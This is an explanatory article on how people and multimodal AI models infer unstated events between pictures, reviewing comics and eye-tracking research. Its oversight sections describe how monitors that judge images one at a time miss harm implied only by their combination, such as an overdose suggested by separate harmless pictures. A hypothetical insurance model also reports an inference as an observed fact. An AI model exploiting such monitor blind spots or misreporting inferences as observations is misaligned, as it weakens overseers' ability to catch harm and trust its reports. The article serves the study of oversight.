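# How multimodal models infer unstated events across image sequences, and what that means for oversight

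## What is a bridging inference in a sequence of pictures?

A bridging inference is a person's conclusion that an unstated event connects two things they have seen, heard or read. Suppose one picture shows a boy throwing a ball towards a house, and the next shows a man looking out through a broken window. Neither picture shows the ball hitting the glass, but anyone who follows the story will conclude that it did. Psychologists have studied these inferences since the 1970s, first in written text and later in visual narratives, which are sequences of pictures that tell a story, such as comic strips and wordless picture books. AI models that take images as well as text may also draw conclusions from a handful of photographs about an event that none of them shows.

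Researchers who study picture stories often split an episode into parts, which Magliano, Larson and colleagues (2015) call the beginning state, the bridging event and the end state in *The relative roles of visuospatial and linguistic working memory systems*. In one of their episodes, from a children's book by Mercer Mayer, a boy who wants to catch a frog starts running down a hill, trips on a tree root, and ends up with his feet sticking out of a pond. A viewer who doesn't see the middle picture, or panel, has to infer the trip. In the ball story, the throw is the beginning state, the impact is the bridging event, and the broken window is the end state.

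*Timing Matters* (Şimşek, Papenmeier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "bridging event", the information that connects two points of a story, from a "bridging inference", the deduction a viewer makes to connect them. If the artist adds a panel of the ball going through the pane, viewers can see the bridging event and don't need to infer it.

Smith, Hutson and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging a Gap in Coherence*, use the idea of an event model to explain why viewers make inferences. An event model is a viewer's working mental representation of what is happening, including who is involved, where and when, what they want, and what caused what. A new picture normally fits into that model, but sometimes it doesn't. In another Mayer story, a frog leaps into the air while a band plays, and in the next picture the saxophonist is searching inside his saxophone. Nothing so far explains why he stopped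 playing. Smith and colleagues call this a coherence gap, and the viewer can close it by supposing that the frog jumped into the instrument.

The window picture leaves a similar gap. After the throw, the viewer's event model contains a boy, a ball in the air and a house. Then a stranger appears behind a broken pane, and no picture shows what broke it. If the ball hit the window, that would explain both the broken glass and the man's appearance, since he is presumably looking for whoever threw it. But his reason for looking out is a weaker inference, as are the ideas that he lives there and that the boy didn't mean to break the window. One gap can prompt several inferences, some better supported by the pictures than others.

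### Backward and forward inference

A viewer who has seen only the picture of the boy throwing, and thinks "that's going to break a window", has made a forward inference, expecting a later event from what they have seen so far. If they then see the window picture and think "the ball must have hit the glass", they have made a backward inference, filling in an earlier event after seeing its result. Cohn (2019), in *Being explicit about the implicit*, makes the same distinction between bridging inferences, which are about earlier events, and predictive inferences, which are about later ones.

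Both viewers have the same event in mind, a ball striking a window, but they have different evidence for it. The forward guess can be wrong if the boy misses or a friend catches the ball. The backward inference starts from a window that is certainly broken, so it can only be wrong about the cause. For example, the pane may have broken last week and the ball may have landed in a flower bed.

Cohn, like many psychologists, classes backward-looking inferences broadly as bridging inferences, which is fine for most purposes. But a viewer can reason backward from a single picture without bridging two. Someone who sees only the man at the broken window can infer that something broke the glass. To infer that the boy broke it, they would need to see both pictures and connect them.

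Cartoonists often rely on bridging inferences. Cohn reproduces a strip by Sergio Aragonés in which a man skates backwards, something catches his eye, and in the last panel he is lying in the broken window of an antique shop, though no panel shows the crash.

### Where the idea came from

The psychologist Herbert Clark described bridging inferences in language in his 1975 paper *Bridging*. In one example, a listener hears that one person in a group was missing, and then "It was Mary who left." The second sentence treats it as already known that someone left. The listener searches memory for a departure, finds none, and has to infer that the person was missing because they left, and that this person was Mary. Clark argues that listeners do this because of an implicit agreement with the speaker, who is supposed to choose words that let the listener find or construct the missing link. Listeners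 construct it using their knowledge of the world as well as of English.

In some of Clark's examples, the later sentence makes listeners infer an event they wouldn't have assumed from the earlier one. "John died yesterday" doesn't imply that John was killed, and most listeners wouldn't assume it, but they have to infer it when the next sentence is "The murderer got away." The throwing picture is like the first sentence, because on its own it leaves open whether the ball will hit anything.

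Clark also asked where such reasoning stops, since a person could build a bridge of any length. For example, the ball might have startled a cat, which then knocked a lamp through the window. That story fits both pictures. Clark's rule is to "build the shortest possible bridge" that is consistent with the agreement between speaker and listener. The viewer leaves out the cat and the lamp because they require extra assumptions.

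The rule applies to inferences that the speaker intends. Clark contrasted these with unintended ones, such as the conclusions listeners drew from Richard Nixon's statement "I am not a crook". He meant his account to cover cases where the earlier information comes from something other than language, so it fits a comic strip, whose artist chose the panels so that readers could infer how they connect. But two photographs from a phone may not have been chosen to tell a story. A viewer who applies the rule to them anyway is assuming that someone arranged them so that the shortest link would be the true one.

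Text researchers spent the next two decades arguing over which inferences readers make while reading. Noordman, Vonk and colleagues recount in *Causal Inferences and World Knowledge* that the field first tried to settle this by sorting inferences into types, such as forward or backward and necessary or elaborative. There was some agreement that readers make backward, bridging inferences as they read, because the text would not be coherent without them. In the 1990s two camps formed. Minimalists held that readers infer only what local coherence requires or what easily available information supplies. Constructionists, following *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension* (Graesser, Singer and Trabasso, 1994), held that readers actively search for meaning and try to explain what they read.

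Noordman and colleagues think that whether a reader makes an inference depends more on the reader's knowledge and purpose than on the type of inference. The ball story makes this plausible, because a viewer who doesn't know that balls break windows has no basis for the inference, and a viewer who is counting the people in each picture may never make it.

In *Understanding Comics* (1993), the cartoonist Scott McCloud described a version of this idea for comics. He called it closure, which he defined as "observing the parts but perceiving the whole". Shores (2016) goes through the argument with quotations in *McCloud (ch.3) Understanding Comics*. In McCloud's best-known example, one panel shows a man raising an axe over a terrified victim, and the other shows a scream over the city. The killing happens in the gutter, the blank space between panels, and McCloud makes the reader an accomplice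 to it. He drew the raised axe, he writes, but "I'm not the one who let it drop". Each reader decides how hard the blow was and who screamed.

McCloud used "closure" for more than bridging. The term also covered seeing a face in a circle with two dots and a line, and seeing continuous motion in a rapid series of stills, neither of which involves inferring an event. He thought readers would find some connection between panels even when the artist had put none there. Cohn treats the closure that happens between panels as bridging inference, and criticizes McCloud's account on two points. McCloud assigned each jump between panels to one of six types, but in real comics the place, characters and action may all change at once, each by a different amount. The account is also vague about what in the drawings prompts a reader to infer something.

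AI researchers took the word "closure" directly from McCloud. In *The Amazing Mysteries of the Gutter*, Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2016) divided closure into understanding each panel and then making connective inferences across panels. They collected about 1.2 million panels from old American comic books to test whether computers could do it. In one of their tasks, the model gets three panels and picks the picture that comes next. This is closer to forward inference than to bridging, so a score on the task would not directly measure whether a model can look at a broken window and infer that a ball broke it.

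### Inferring, reporting and acting

Suppose the viewer is now an AI model at an insurance company, and the two pictures are attached to a claim. The model might infer that the ball broke the window. It might also report that inference as an observation, writing in the claim file that the photographs show the ball smashing the glass. Or it might act on the inference by drafting a letter asking the boy's parents to pay.

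People and machines can do any one of these without the others. A careful witness might say, "I didn't see it hit, but it must have," while a less careful one reports having seen the impact. Psychologists call that error event completion, a term from Strickland and Keil's *Event completion*. A model could draft the letter without having mentioned the ball in its description of the pictures. It could also write that a ball smashed a window only because boys, balls and windows often appear together in stories, without having connected these two pictures.

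This limits what any one test can prove. If a researcher asks a model what probably happened between the pictures and it picks the right answer from a list, the model can identify the event when asked. That doesn't show whether it would have inferred the impact unprompted, halfway through a stack of claims. Asking whether any picture shows the ball touching the glass tests the model's report of what the pictures show, and the right answer is no, even if the model has correctly inferred the impact. Neither question tests whether the letter would be sent.

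### What a monitor can see

The model in the insurance example is a multimodal model, which takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. It is also the target model, the one whose inferences and actions somebody wants to oversee. The monitor, which does the overseeing, can be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts material into categories such as safe and unsafe) or a second AI model. It may check the target model's inputs, its outputs, its written reasoning or the activity inside its network.

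OpenAI offers developers a simple monitor of this sort. A developer can get moderation scores for both the input and the output along with a model's text. The model writes its text as usual, and the developer is meant to check the scores before showing the text to a user or letting other software act on it.

Suppose a monitor checks images one at a time. It detects a boy, a ball and a house in the throwing picture, and a man and some broken glass in the window picture. Both descriptions may be perfect, but neither includes the impact. Improving its image recognition wouldn't help, because neither picture shows the impact.

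If we replace the picture of the boy with one of the same man on his doorstep, patting his pockets in front of a locked door, the likely story is that he forgot his key and broke the window to get in. The window picture hasn't changed, but it now suggests a different culprit and motive. A monitor that judges each image separately has to give the window picture the same verdict in both stories. If it flags a set only when at least one image fails, it will pass any set of images that each pass, whatever they imply together. Summing the scores doesn't solve this, because the window picture adds the same amount to the total whichever picture came before it.

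The unstated event can be more serious than a broken window. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pictures of scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. Each picture is harmless alone, but together they suggest an overdose.

Showing the monitor every image at once removes this obstacle, but the monitor still has to infer the right connection and avoid ones the pictures don't support. It may also infer a different connection from the target model. Given the pictures of the man on the doorstep and then the broken window, the monitor might infer a burglary, while the target model infers that the man forgot his key. The monitor would then predict that the target model will call the police, when the target model is about to look up a locksmith.

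## How do people fill in an event that a picture story leaves out?

Psychologists often study this by taking a picture out of a story and seeing how viewers' responses change. If viewers then spend longer on the next picture, or mention an event that no picture showed, they have probably made a bridging inference. These experiments give good evidence that people make such inferences while looking through picture stories, but weaker evidence about whether a particular viewer made one, because people slow down over pictures for other reasons too.

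### The missing-event experiment

Magliano and colleagues ran the version of the experiment that several later studies reuse. They took six of Mercer Mayer's wordless stories about a boy, a dog and a frog, each 24 to 26 pictures long, and chose four episodes from each. Every episode had a beginning state, a bridging event (such as the boy falling into the pond) and an end state. They also erased much of the background scenery because some drawings had far more of it than others.

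Forty students at Kansas State University viewed all six stories on a screen, one picture at a time, pressing a button when they were ready to move on. In each story, two of the four episodes lacked their bridging picture. The researchers varied which two, so some students saw the boy trip and others went straight from the picture of the hill to the picture of the pond. Nothing marked the gaps, and the students' only other task was to write a short summary of each story at the end.

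In this design, both groups look at the same drawing of two feet sticking out of a pond. If one group looks for longer, the difference has to come from what they saw before the drawing.

Students looked at the end state for longer when the bridging picture was missing. *Viewing Static Visual Narratives* (Loschky, Hutson and colleagues, 2018) reports averages of about 2.8 seconds without the bridging picture and 2.45 seconds with it. The effect size was 0.60, or about 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. (The paper also gives averages of 2.74 and 2.56 seconds, which are closer because they combine the end state with the picture after it.) Viewing times for that next picture didn't differ between the two conditions, so the missing event slowed students only on the picture that needed explaining.

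Viewing times don't show what anyone was thinking, so Magliano and colleagues had also run a pilot study with 36 other students, who typed their understanding of the story after each end state. Two raters checked the answers for phrases that named the bridging event, such as "tripped" or "fell". Students named the event in 59% of their answers when the bridging picture was missing, compared with 42% when they had seen it.

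Students were more likely to mention the boy tripping when they hadn't seen it happen. Magliano and colleagues expected this because they thought that inferring an event makes it more active in memory than seeing it. Another possible explanation is that students who had just seen the boy trip saw no need to mention it. Either way, the 17-point difference suggests that many students inferred the missing event. But 41% of the answers didn't name it, and we can't tell whether those students failed to infer it or inferred it without writing it down.

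### Thinking harder or looking harder

Hutson, Magliano and Loschky (2018), in *Understanding Moment-to-Moment Processing of Visual Narratives*, tested two explanations of how viewers use the extra third of a second by tracking the eyes of 79 students as they went through the same stories. People look at a picture in a series of brief pauses, called fixations, with quick jumps between them. If inferring an event mainly takes harder thinking, each fixation should last longer, as it does when readers have to work out what a pronoun refers to. If viewers search the picture for clues, they should make more fixations.

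Timing gave researchers a decent reason to expect that inferring a missing event would make viewers think harder without changing where they look. Earlier studies suggest that a bridging inference takes about 400 milliseconds, but viewers choose where to look next about 250 milliseconds into an average fixation on a scene. The inference might therefore come too late to guide the eyes.

The data favoured the search account. Viewers made about 11 fixations when the bridging picture was missing and about 9 when it was present, but the average length of a fixation was nearly identical, at 218.5 and 218.6 milliseconds. The conditions began to differ at around the fifth fixation, a little over a second into viewing. Hutson and colleagues take this as roughly how long people need to notice that something doesn't follow.

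Counting fixations isn't quite enough to tell whether viewers are searching a picture, though. Someone who looks at it for longer while thinking will keep moving their eyes and make extra fixations anyway, so it matters where those fixations land.

Hutson and colleagues checked this with a second group of 42 students, who saw the complete stories and then both versions of each episode, with the bridging action named. The students clicked on the parts of the end state that they thought would help somebody infer the missing action. The researchers compared these clicks with the areas of each picture that the eye-tracked viewers had looked at more in one condition than in the other. The correlation was 0.32 when the bridging picture was missing and 0.22 when it was present. When the researchers matched clicks to the wrong pictures, the correlation fell to 0.07. The difference between 0.32 and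 0.22 isn't large, but it is statistically significant, and it is hard to explain if viewers' eyes were only drifting while they thought.

One episode shows what such a search might involve. A big frog and a little frog are riding on a turtle's back, and the big one is angry at the little one. In the missing picture, the big frog kicks the little one off. In the end state, the little frog sits on the ground crying while the boy, the dog and the turtle glare at the big frog, who is still on the turtle. Viewers who hadn't seen the kick looked more at the characters' faces, and most of the clicks also landed there. The faces show who is upset and who is getting the blame. Viewers infer the rest from their general knowledge that a kick or a shove can knock somebody to the ground.

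Viewers may look at the faces to come up with an explanation or to check one they already have. Hutson and colleagues think both may happen, but their data can't separate the two. The students who clicked knew the answer, so their clicks show which details look useful in hindsight. The eye-tracked viewers couldn't look back at earlier pictures, as readers of a comics page can, so they could search only the end state.

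Hutson and colleagues suggest that viewers search the picture instead of just thinking because looking takes less effort. Only the last three or four objects a person has looked at stay highly active in memory, and people tend to look at an object again rather than rely on memory, even when remembering it would be easy.

### Does the inference need words?

The stories have no words, but viewers might still use language to make sense of them. Magliano and colleagues tested this by giving people something else to hold in working memory, the limited short-term store for information we are using. If an inference depends on a particular part of working memory, filling that part with other material should make the inference harder.

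In this experiment, 158 students went through the same stories. Just before each end state, some had to memorize a sequence of seven colour words, and others a sequence of seven dots appearing in the corners of the screen. They recalled the sequence straight after the end-state picture. Control groups saw the same words or dots but were told to ignore them. The students who had to memorize the sequences did make an effort, getting 67% of the words and 55% of the dots right, when guessing would give 25%.

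When a bridging picture was missing, the control groups viewed the end state for 638 milliseconds longer, but students who had to remember words or dots viewed it for only 370 milliseconds longer. The effect size was 0.49 for the control groups and 0.29 for the students with a memory task. Remembering words and remembering dots interfered to a similar degree, and Magliano and colleagues conclude that viewers use both linguistic and visuospatial working memory to make bridging inferences.

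A third experiment tested whether viewers silently talk themselves through the story. Some students repeated the word "the" out loud while looking at the pictures, which makes inner speech very difficult. Others clicked a mouse or did nothing extra. Across the 122 students whose data the researchers kept, a missing picture still added about 360 milliseconds, and the three groups didn't differ significantly. If language helps, it probably does so at a deeper level than inner speech.

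I'd put less weight on the language conclusion than on the eye-tracking result, for two reasons.

The first is that both memory tasks involved keeping items in order, and people can also remember the positions of dots in words ("top left, bottom right"). Magliano and colleagues suggest that both tasks may have interfered because they used memory for sequences. They note that an earlier study of written stories, by Fincher-Kiefer and D'Agostino, used memory tasks that didn't require remembering an order and found no such interference with bridging inferences. If sequence memory is what matters, the experiment provides little evidence about the role of words.

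The other reason is that the students with something to remember may have been hurrying to the recall test before they forgot the sequence. Magliano and colleagues reject this explanation because these students took about 600 milliseconds longer per picture than the students in the first experiment, who had nothing to remember. But the comparison is wrong because the first experiment had no words or dots interrupting the story. The students with a memory task averaged 3.11 seconds, which was faster than the 3.83 seconds averaged by the control groups who saw the same interruptions, as the hurrying explanation predicts.

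Hurrying probably doesn't fully explain why students spent less extra time when a picture was missing. Their viewing times fell by about 19%, and a proportional drop would have cut the extra time from 638 to about 520 milliseconds, but it fell to 370. However, people in a rush may skip the extra looking that an inference requires.

### A theory of the steps

Loschky, Magliano and their collaborators have built these findings into the Scene Perception and Event Comprehension Theory, or SPECT. It separates what happens within a single fixation, which they call the front end, from what happens in memory across many fixations, which they call the back end. Loschky and colleagues describe a process that goes roughly like this:

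1. The viewer extracts information from the picture. Recognizing the general scene, such as a forest, takes less than one fixation. Recognizing what a character is doing, such as riding a turtle, takes about two.
2. During the same fixation, the viewer selects where to look next. Eye-catching features of the picture affect this choice, and so does the viewer's understanding of the story.
3. At the start of a story or a new event, the viewer lays the foundation of an event model: where this is, who is there and what they're doing.
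4. The viewer maps new information onto that model for as long as it fits. If there is a gap, a bridging inference can close it.
5. If the new information doesn't fit, or if the characters, place or goals change too much, the viewer shifts to a new event model. The old one goes into long-term memory, and the viewer lays a new foundation.

The first two steps repeat several times a second, while the others can continue across several pictures. What viewers see changes their event model, and a problem with that model also changes where they look. SPECT uses this second effect to explain the extra fixations on the frogs' faces.

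Loschky, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The role of event understanding in guiding attentional selection in real-world scenes*, rank viewers' understanding of events third among influences on where they look, behind their task and the eye-catching features of the scene. They use the opening of the film *Touch of Evil*, in which someone hides a time bomb in a car. Viewers who kept the bomb in mind looked at the car's trunk, which a computer model of eye-catching features didn't predict, but they also looked at a couple walking down the street, which it did. Movement attracts the eye more than almost anything else in a scene, so viewers' understanding may guide their gaze more when they look at a still drawing.

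### Updating the story or starting a new one

SPECT treats mapping and shifting as separate processes, but both take time, so either could explain a long look at a picture. An experiment with 80 university students in Germany separated the two using six-picture clips from the same Mayer stories. The researchers either showed the bridging picture or replaced it with a blank, then either continued the story or cut to pictures from a different clip.

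When the story continued, the students spent longer on the next picture if they had just seen a blank. When the story cut to something else, they spent longer still, but the blank made no difference. This makes sense if the students were starting a new event model after the cut, since they would have no reason to work out how the old event ended. They were also far more likely to mark the next picture as the start of a new event after a cut than when the story continued.

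Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that mapping and shifting are distinct. But the test is fairly extreme. Few comics jump to an unrelated scene in the middle of an action, and a blank panel, unlike a silently removed picture, shows viewers that something is missing. Milder gaps could be harder to assign to one process or the other.

Smith and colleagues went back to removing pictures silently and asked how the two processes work together. One possibility is that a gap makes viewers feel that a new event has started, which prompts them to work harder at explaining it. The pictures that get the most explanations should then also be the ones viewers most often mark as new events. The other possibility is that a good explanation closes the gap, so viewers don't need a new event model, and the pictures with the most explanations should get the fewest marks.

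Forty-eight students looked through the stories and then marked the pictures where the situation changed. Another 21 students, at a different university, said their thoughts aloud after every picture. Removing the bridging picture raised the share of end states marked as a new situation from 24% to 31%, and the average number of explanations per end state from 1.42 to 1.67.

But when the bridging picture was missing, end states that drew more explanations were marked as new events less often, which supports the idea that explaining a gap removes the need to start afresh. In the saxophone episode from the previous section, little could have happened between the frog's leap and the musician's search, and viewers gave many explanations and rarely marked a new event. For an episode that ends with the boy scolding the big frog while the little one cries, they gave few explanations and often marked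 a new event. More could have happened in that gap, so each possible explanation had less support.

This relationship is weak, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero. It also holds across pictures rather than people. The students who explained a gap weren't the ones who decided whether a new event had begun, so nobody has shown that a viewer who finds an explanation is less likely to start a new event model. When the bridging picture was present, the relationship unexpectedly reversed, and more explanations went with more marks. Smith and colleagues suggest that viewers who already understood the main action turned to the background and wondered, for example, why the other musicians were angry. That could be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

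In their spoken comments, the students mostly described or explained the picture and made very few predictions. So they seem to have inferred missing events mainly backward, after seeing the results, which fits with the slowdown appearing on the end state. Smith and colleagues caution that thinking aloud may not capture every prediction.

### Other reasons to slow down

If a viewer spends an extra half second on the picture of the feet in the pond, how confident should we be that they inferred the trip?

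Loschky and colleagues report that people look longest at the first picture of a story, when there is no earlier event to connect it to. People also look longer at pictures that begin a new event, and they make more fixations on them. So long looks and large numbers of fixations are not unique to bridging inferences. One useful difference is that fixations get shorter on pictures that begin a new event, whereas Hutson and colleagues found no change in fixation length when a bridging picture was missing.

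Switching between pictures and text can also slow people down. Şimşek and colleagues included the bridging event in every version of their stories, but sometimes switched from pictures to text, or from text to pictures, to present it. The switch made viewers slower on the bridging panel and, to a lesser extent, on the end state. Interruptions seem to slow people down too. In the working memory experiment, students who only watched words or dots go by before the end state took longer over it than students in the first experiment, who saw the story without a break.

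The original experiment deals with several of these problems. It compares the same drawing with and without the bridging picture, in a story that never changes format, and it checks that the delay is gone by the next picture. It can't rule out that some viewers noticed the gap but failed to fill it. They might have been confused for a moment and moved on, or decided that a new event had begun. The rise from 24% to 31% in Smith and colleagues' study suggests that at least a few viewers do the latter. The average slowdown of a third of a second could easily come from a mix of viewers who inferred the trip and viewers who gave up.

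The think-aloud answers help here because they name the event. A viewer who types that the boy tripped is clearly not just confused. Later memory tests, in which people wrongly recognize the missing pictures, and recordings of brain activity also suggest that viewers infer the event. But asking people to explain a picture may make them work out something they would have skipped when just flipping through the story. Some students who saw the trip also didn't mention it, so silence isn't good evidence that a viewer missed it.

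In these experiments, the viewers who were timed were also different people from those who reported their thoughts. The results show that removing a picture makes people slower on average and more likely to mention the missing event, but they don't show that the slow viewers are the ones who made the inference. Smith and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of response from the same people, on consecutive viewings of the same stories. Even then, viewers would already know how a story ends when they saw it the second time.

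## Which cues tell readers what happened, and how far do readers agree?

Comic artists who leave out an event often put something in its place. In the ball story, the artist could replace the picture of the impact with a big jagged star, the word "CRASH!", or a neighbour wincing at something outside the frame. Readers still have to infer that the ball broke the window, but they have a hint. Sound words seem to help readers more than stars do, though no hint works as well as showing the event. Readers also disagree about missing events more than one might expect. The share who name the event that the artist drew ranges from nearly everyone for some strips to almost nobody for others.

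### Ways to hint at an event

Cartoonists often draw a small star where two things collide. If they enlarge it to fill a whole panel, it becomes what Cohn calls an action star. Readers can tell from it that something sudden happened, but not what. A fight cloud, the ball of dust with fists and feet sticking out, can only stand for a fight that lasts a while, whereas an action star stands for a single moment.

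A sound word also narrows the possibilities. In one comic that Cohn reproduces, a woman uses a stapler to defend herself against a monster, and the key panel contains only "Pa-chunk!" Manfredi, Cohn and Kutas (2017), in *When a hit sounds like a kiss*, recorded readers' brain responses to words that replaced the main event of a strip. The responses suggested that readers found a description such as "Punch!" more surprising than a sound such as "Pow!", and that they had trouble with words that didn't fit the story, such as "Smooch!" in place of a punch.

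Onlookers range from revealing almost nothing about an event to revealing nearly everything. A passive onlooker watches with a blank face. A reactive onlooker looks surprised or disgusted, so readers know that something has happened. An echoic onlooker copies the event with their own body. In a webcomic strip about a man trying to pick up women at a bar, we see only his friend, who winces and grabs his own crotch, and we can infer where the man has just been kicked. An onlooker can also describe the event aloud, so that readers have to imagine only what it looked like.

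Artists can also replace the event with a related object, such as a flying bullet casing for a gunshot, or with a metaphor, such as a kettle boiling over between an argument and a black eye. Cohn ranks all these devices from least to most revealing, starting with a missing panel and ending with the talkative onlooker. He based the ranking on what the panels contain, and left experiments to measure how much inference each device requires.

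### Five devices compared

Klomberg and Cohn (2022), in *Picture perfect peaks*, ran an experiment with 30 wordless, four-panel *Peanuts* strips in which the third panel shows the main event. They made five replacements for that panel in each strip. For a strip in which a character holding a kite slams into a tree, the replacements were an action star, a sound word, onlookers shaking as if they had hit the tree too, the kite on its own, and a hammer striking an anvil.

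The 117 participants viewed the strips one panel at a time, at their own pace. Each person saw only one version of each strip and rated it from 1 (hard to understand) to 7 (easy). The viewing times below are per panel, averaged over the third and fourth panels.

| Third panel | Average viewing time | Rated ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Original event | 1.47 seconds | Highest |
| Sound word | 1.40 seconds | Second |
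| Action star | 1.54 seconds | Joint third |
| Related object | 1.60 seconds | Joint third |
| Echoic onlooker | 1.67 seconds | Joint lowest |
| Metaphor | 1.79 seconds | Joint lowest |

People appeared to read the sound-word strips slightly faster than the originals, but only because they spent so little time on the panel that contains one word. On the fourth panel, which shows the aftermath, they were slower after each of the five devices than after the original event. They seem to do most of the inferring on that panel, as they do when a picture is missing.

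The delay on the fourth panel was shorter after a sound word than after an action star, probably because a star can stand for any collision, while a particular sound suits only some. The delay was longest after metaphors. For example, readers shown a hammer and an anvil have to work out that the event didn't involve a hammer.

Klomberg and Cohn tested another 70 people to see whether two cues help more than one, adding sound words to the stars, onlookers, metaphors and original events. People spent roughly 85 to 160 milliseconds longer on a panel when it had a sound word, but they didn't read the next panel significantly faster or find the strip easier to understand. Klomberg and Cohn suggest that readers treat a sound word as decoration when there is also a picture to look at. There were some signs that sound words helped with onlookers and metaphors, but the experiment may have been too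 small to confirm them.

Klomberg and Cohn also tried to explain the results by general properties of the devices, such as whether a panel contains explicit information about the event. More explicit devices went with higher ratings and faster viewing of the next panel. Klomberg and Cohn report that three such properties together explained 52.7% of the variance in the first experiment's ratings. But they also report an R² (the usual measure of variance explained) of 0.28, so the correct figure is 28%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The larger number seems to be the correlation before squaring.

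A bigger limitation is that nobody asked these 117 people what they thought had happened, so their ratings of how easy a strip was to understand are a poor measure of whether they inferred the right event. A reader who wrongly infers that the character tripped over a root may still find the strip easy to understand. Klomberg and Cohn had asked a separate group to name the missing events, and the strips whose events were easier to name got slightly lower ratings. Klomberg and Cohn suggest that a hint can clash with what a reader has already imagined.

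### Knowing that something happened

A reader who sees an action star may realize at once that an event is hidden, or may notice the gap only when they reach the aftermath. Viewing times can't easily separate these possibilities, so researchers have measured scalp voltages while people look at each panel, focusing on two responses. The N400 is a negative shift that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word or picture appears, and it is larger when the meaning is unexpected or hard to connect with what came before. The P600 is a later positive shift that researchers associate with updating or revising an understanding.

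Cohn describes an experiment he ran with Marta Kutas on onlookers in comic strips. In one strip, Charlie Brown throws a ball for Snoopy and watches something outside the frame, and then Linus comes back with the ball in his mouth. Charlie Brown's face is neutral as he watches in one version and surprised in another.

The surprised face produced a larger P600 than the neutral one, and a picture of the event itself produced a larger one still. On the final panel, readers who had seen the neutral face showed more updating, while those who had seen the surprised face responded much as if they had seen the event. So it seems that readers could tell from the surprised face that something important was happening, while those who saw the neutral face found out only from the aftermath. But readers couldn't tell from either face that Linus is the one fetching the ball. The P600 also can't be a marker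 of inference itself, because it was largest when readers saw the event and had nothing to infer.

In a 2021 experiment at Tilburg University, 24 people saw 60 six-panel *Peanuts* strips. The experimenters either left the panel with the main event intact, replaced it with an action star, or replaced it with a "noise" panel made by scrambling the lines of the stars.

The stars and the scrambled lines both produced a larger N400 than the intact event, and didn't differ from each other. A little later, the stars produced a larger positive response, possibly a P600, than the scrambled lines did. This suggests that readers infer something like "an event happens here" from a star, but not from scrambled lines.

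The star didn't seem to make the next panel any easier to process than a scribble did, though. Brain responses to that panel differed from responses after the intact event in much the same way whether it followed a star or a scribble. Comprehensibility ratings were also nearly identical, at 4.5 out of 7 for strips with stars and 4.6 for those with scribbles, compared with 5.3 for intact strips. Knowing that an event is hidden appears to be separate from working out which event it was, and readers do much of that working out when they see the aftermath.

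The study had only 24 participants, so the result needs a larger replication. The difference between stars and scribbles appeared over just one of the scalp regions tested, and it could also have arisen because readers were recognizing a familiar kind of panel rather than updating the story.

These experiments also showed one panel at a time, which is not how people read a comic. *Coming up next* (2025) reports that reading suffers when upcoming panels are hidden, and that readers use information from at least two panels ahead. On a printed page, a reader may glimpse the broken window before reaching the star.

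### Do picture stories have a grammar?

Cohn explains the action star with Visual Narrative Grammar, a theory in which panels play roles in a sequence much as words play roles in a sentence. An Establisher introduces the characters, an Initial starts the action, a Peak contains the climax, and a Release shows the aftermath. The ball story could have a panel for each: the boy in the yard, the throw, the impact, and the man at the window. A group of panels can also play a single role in a longer story.

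*In defense of a "grammar" in the visual language of comics* (Cohn, 2018) compares these roles with parts of speech. Just as "dance" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, a picture of someone standing still can open a story or close it. An action star replaces a Peak roughly as a pronoun replaces a noun. Readers learn these patterns from the comics they read, so people who grew up with manga may know different patterns from people who grew up with American strips.

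The linguists John Bateman and Janina Wildfeuer think such a grammar is unnecessary. In the passages that Cohn quotes in his reply, they call the notion of a grammar "deeply problematic" and argue that very few properties of natural-language grammars apply to comics. They propose that readers work out how each image relates to the last and update their interpretation as they go. SPECT, the theory described in the previous section, also has no grammar. It explains picture stories with the same processes of attention and event understanding that people use for ordinary scenes.

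Some of the best evidence that image sequences have a grammar comes from inserting blank panels at different points. *Segmenting Visual Narratives* (Cohn, Holcomb and colleagues) found that a blank disrupts readers more inside a group of panels than between two groups. *The grammar of visual narrative* (Cohn, Jackendoff and colleagues) found that brain responses to such interruptions resemble responses to broken syntax. Since the blanks contain nothing, the difference must come from where they fall. But a blank inside a group usually also interrupts an event, so we would expect the same result even if there were no grammar.

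Another experiment, which is harder to explain away, used strips whose panels had the right roles in the right order but came from unrelated stories, like a grammatical sentence that makes no sense. People responded to panels in these strips more slowly than in normal strips but faster than in fully scrambled ones, so structure helped even when there was no story to understand. A critic could reply that real actions also tend to have a preparation, a climax and an aftermath, so people might recognize that order without having learned it from comics.

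That reply is weaker for conventions that differ between countries. Manga artists often introduce a scene by giving each character a separate panel, which American artists do less often. *What is your neural function, visual narrative conjunction*, a 2017 study by Cohn and Kutas, found a grammar-like brain response to this pattern whether or not the characters belonged together. Frequent manga readers showed more of this response, while people who rarely read manga relied more on updating their understanding of the scene.

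There is good evidence that people use the same processes to understand events in pictures as in other kinds of story. *Cross-codal integration of bridging-event information in narrative understanding* notes that people divide a story into events at similar points whether they read it or see it in pictures. In a doctoral thesis, Matkin (2025) found that reading comics depends on visuospatial rather than verbal working memory once individual differences are taken into account. This weakens one argument for a close link between comics and language, although a grammar of pictures wouldn't have to use verbal memory.

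The two sides interpret some of the same results differently. In an earlier experiment, people spent about 650 milliseconds on an action star and 750 on a blank panel in the same position, even though a blank has nothing to look at. Cohn concludes that the star served a function in the sequence. But people may have spent longer on the blank because it is stranger than a star. They were also as slow on the next panel after a star as after a blank, which suggests that they had to work out the missing event either way.

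Readers seem to learn conventions for ordering and grouping panels, and general event understanding probably can't fully explain how they do this. But there is much less evidence that these conventions let readers identify a missing event. For example, a reader can recognize the third panel as the Peak, or climax, of the story without knowing what happened in it.

### How far readers agree

To find out how guessable each event in their experiments was, Klomberg and Cohn showed 49 people the 30 strips with the third panel missing and asked what had happened in it. On average, 60% described the original event, with individual strips ranging from 4% to 98%.

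They also measured how far people agreed with each other, whether or not they were right. Average agreement was 67%, and it never fell below 29%. So for the strip where only 4% of people named the original event, at least 29% agreed on something that the artist hadn't drawn. Klomberg and Cohn judged three strips too hard and dropped them from their analysis. For the other 27, the scores for accuracy and agreement were the same, which suggests that the most common answer was usually the correct one. (The paper gives their average as 68%, which is a little too high to be consistent with 60% for the full set.)

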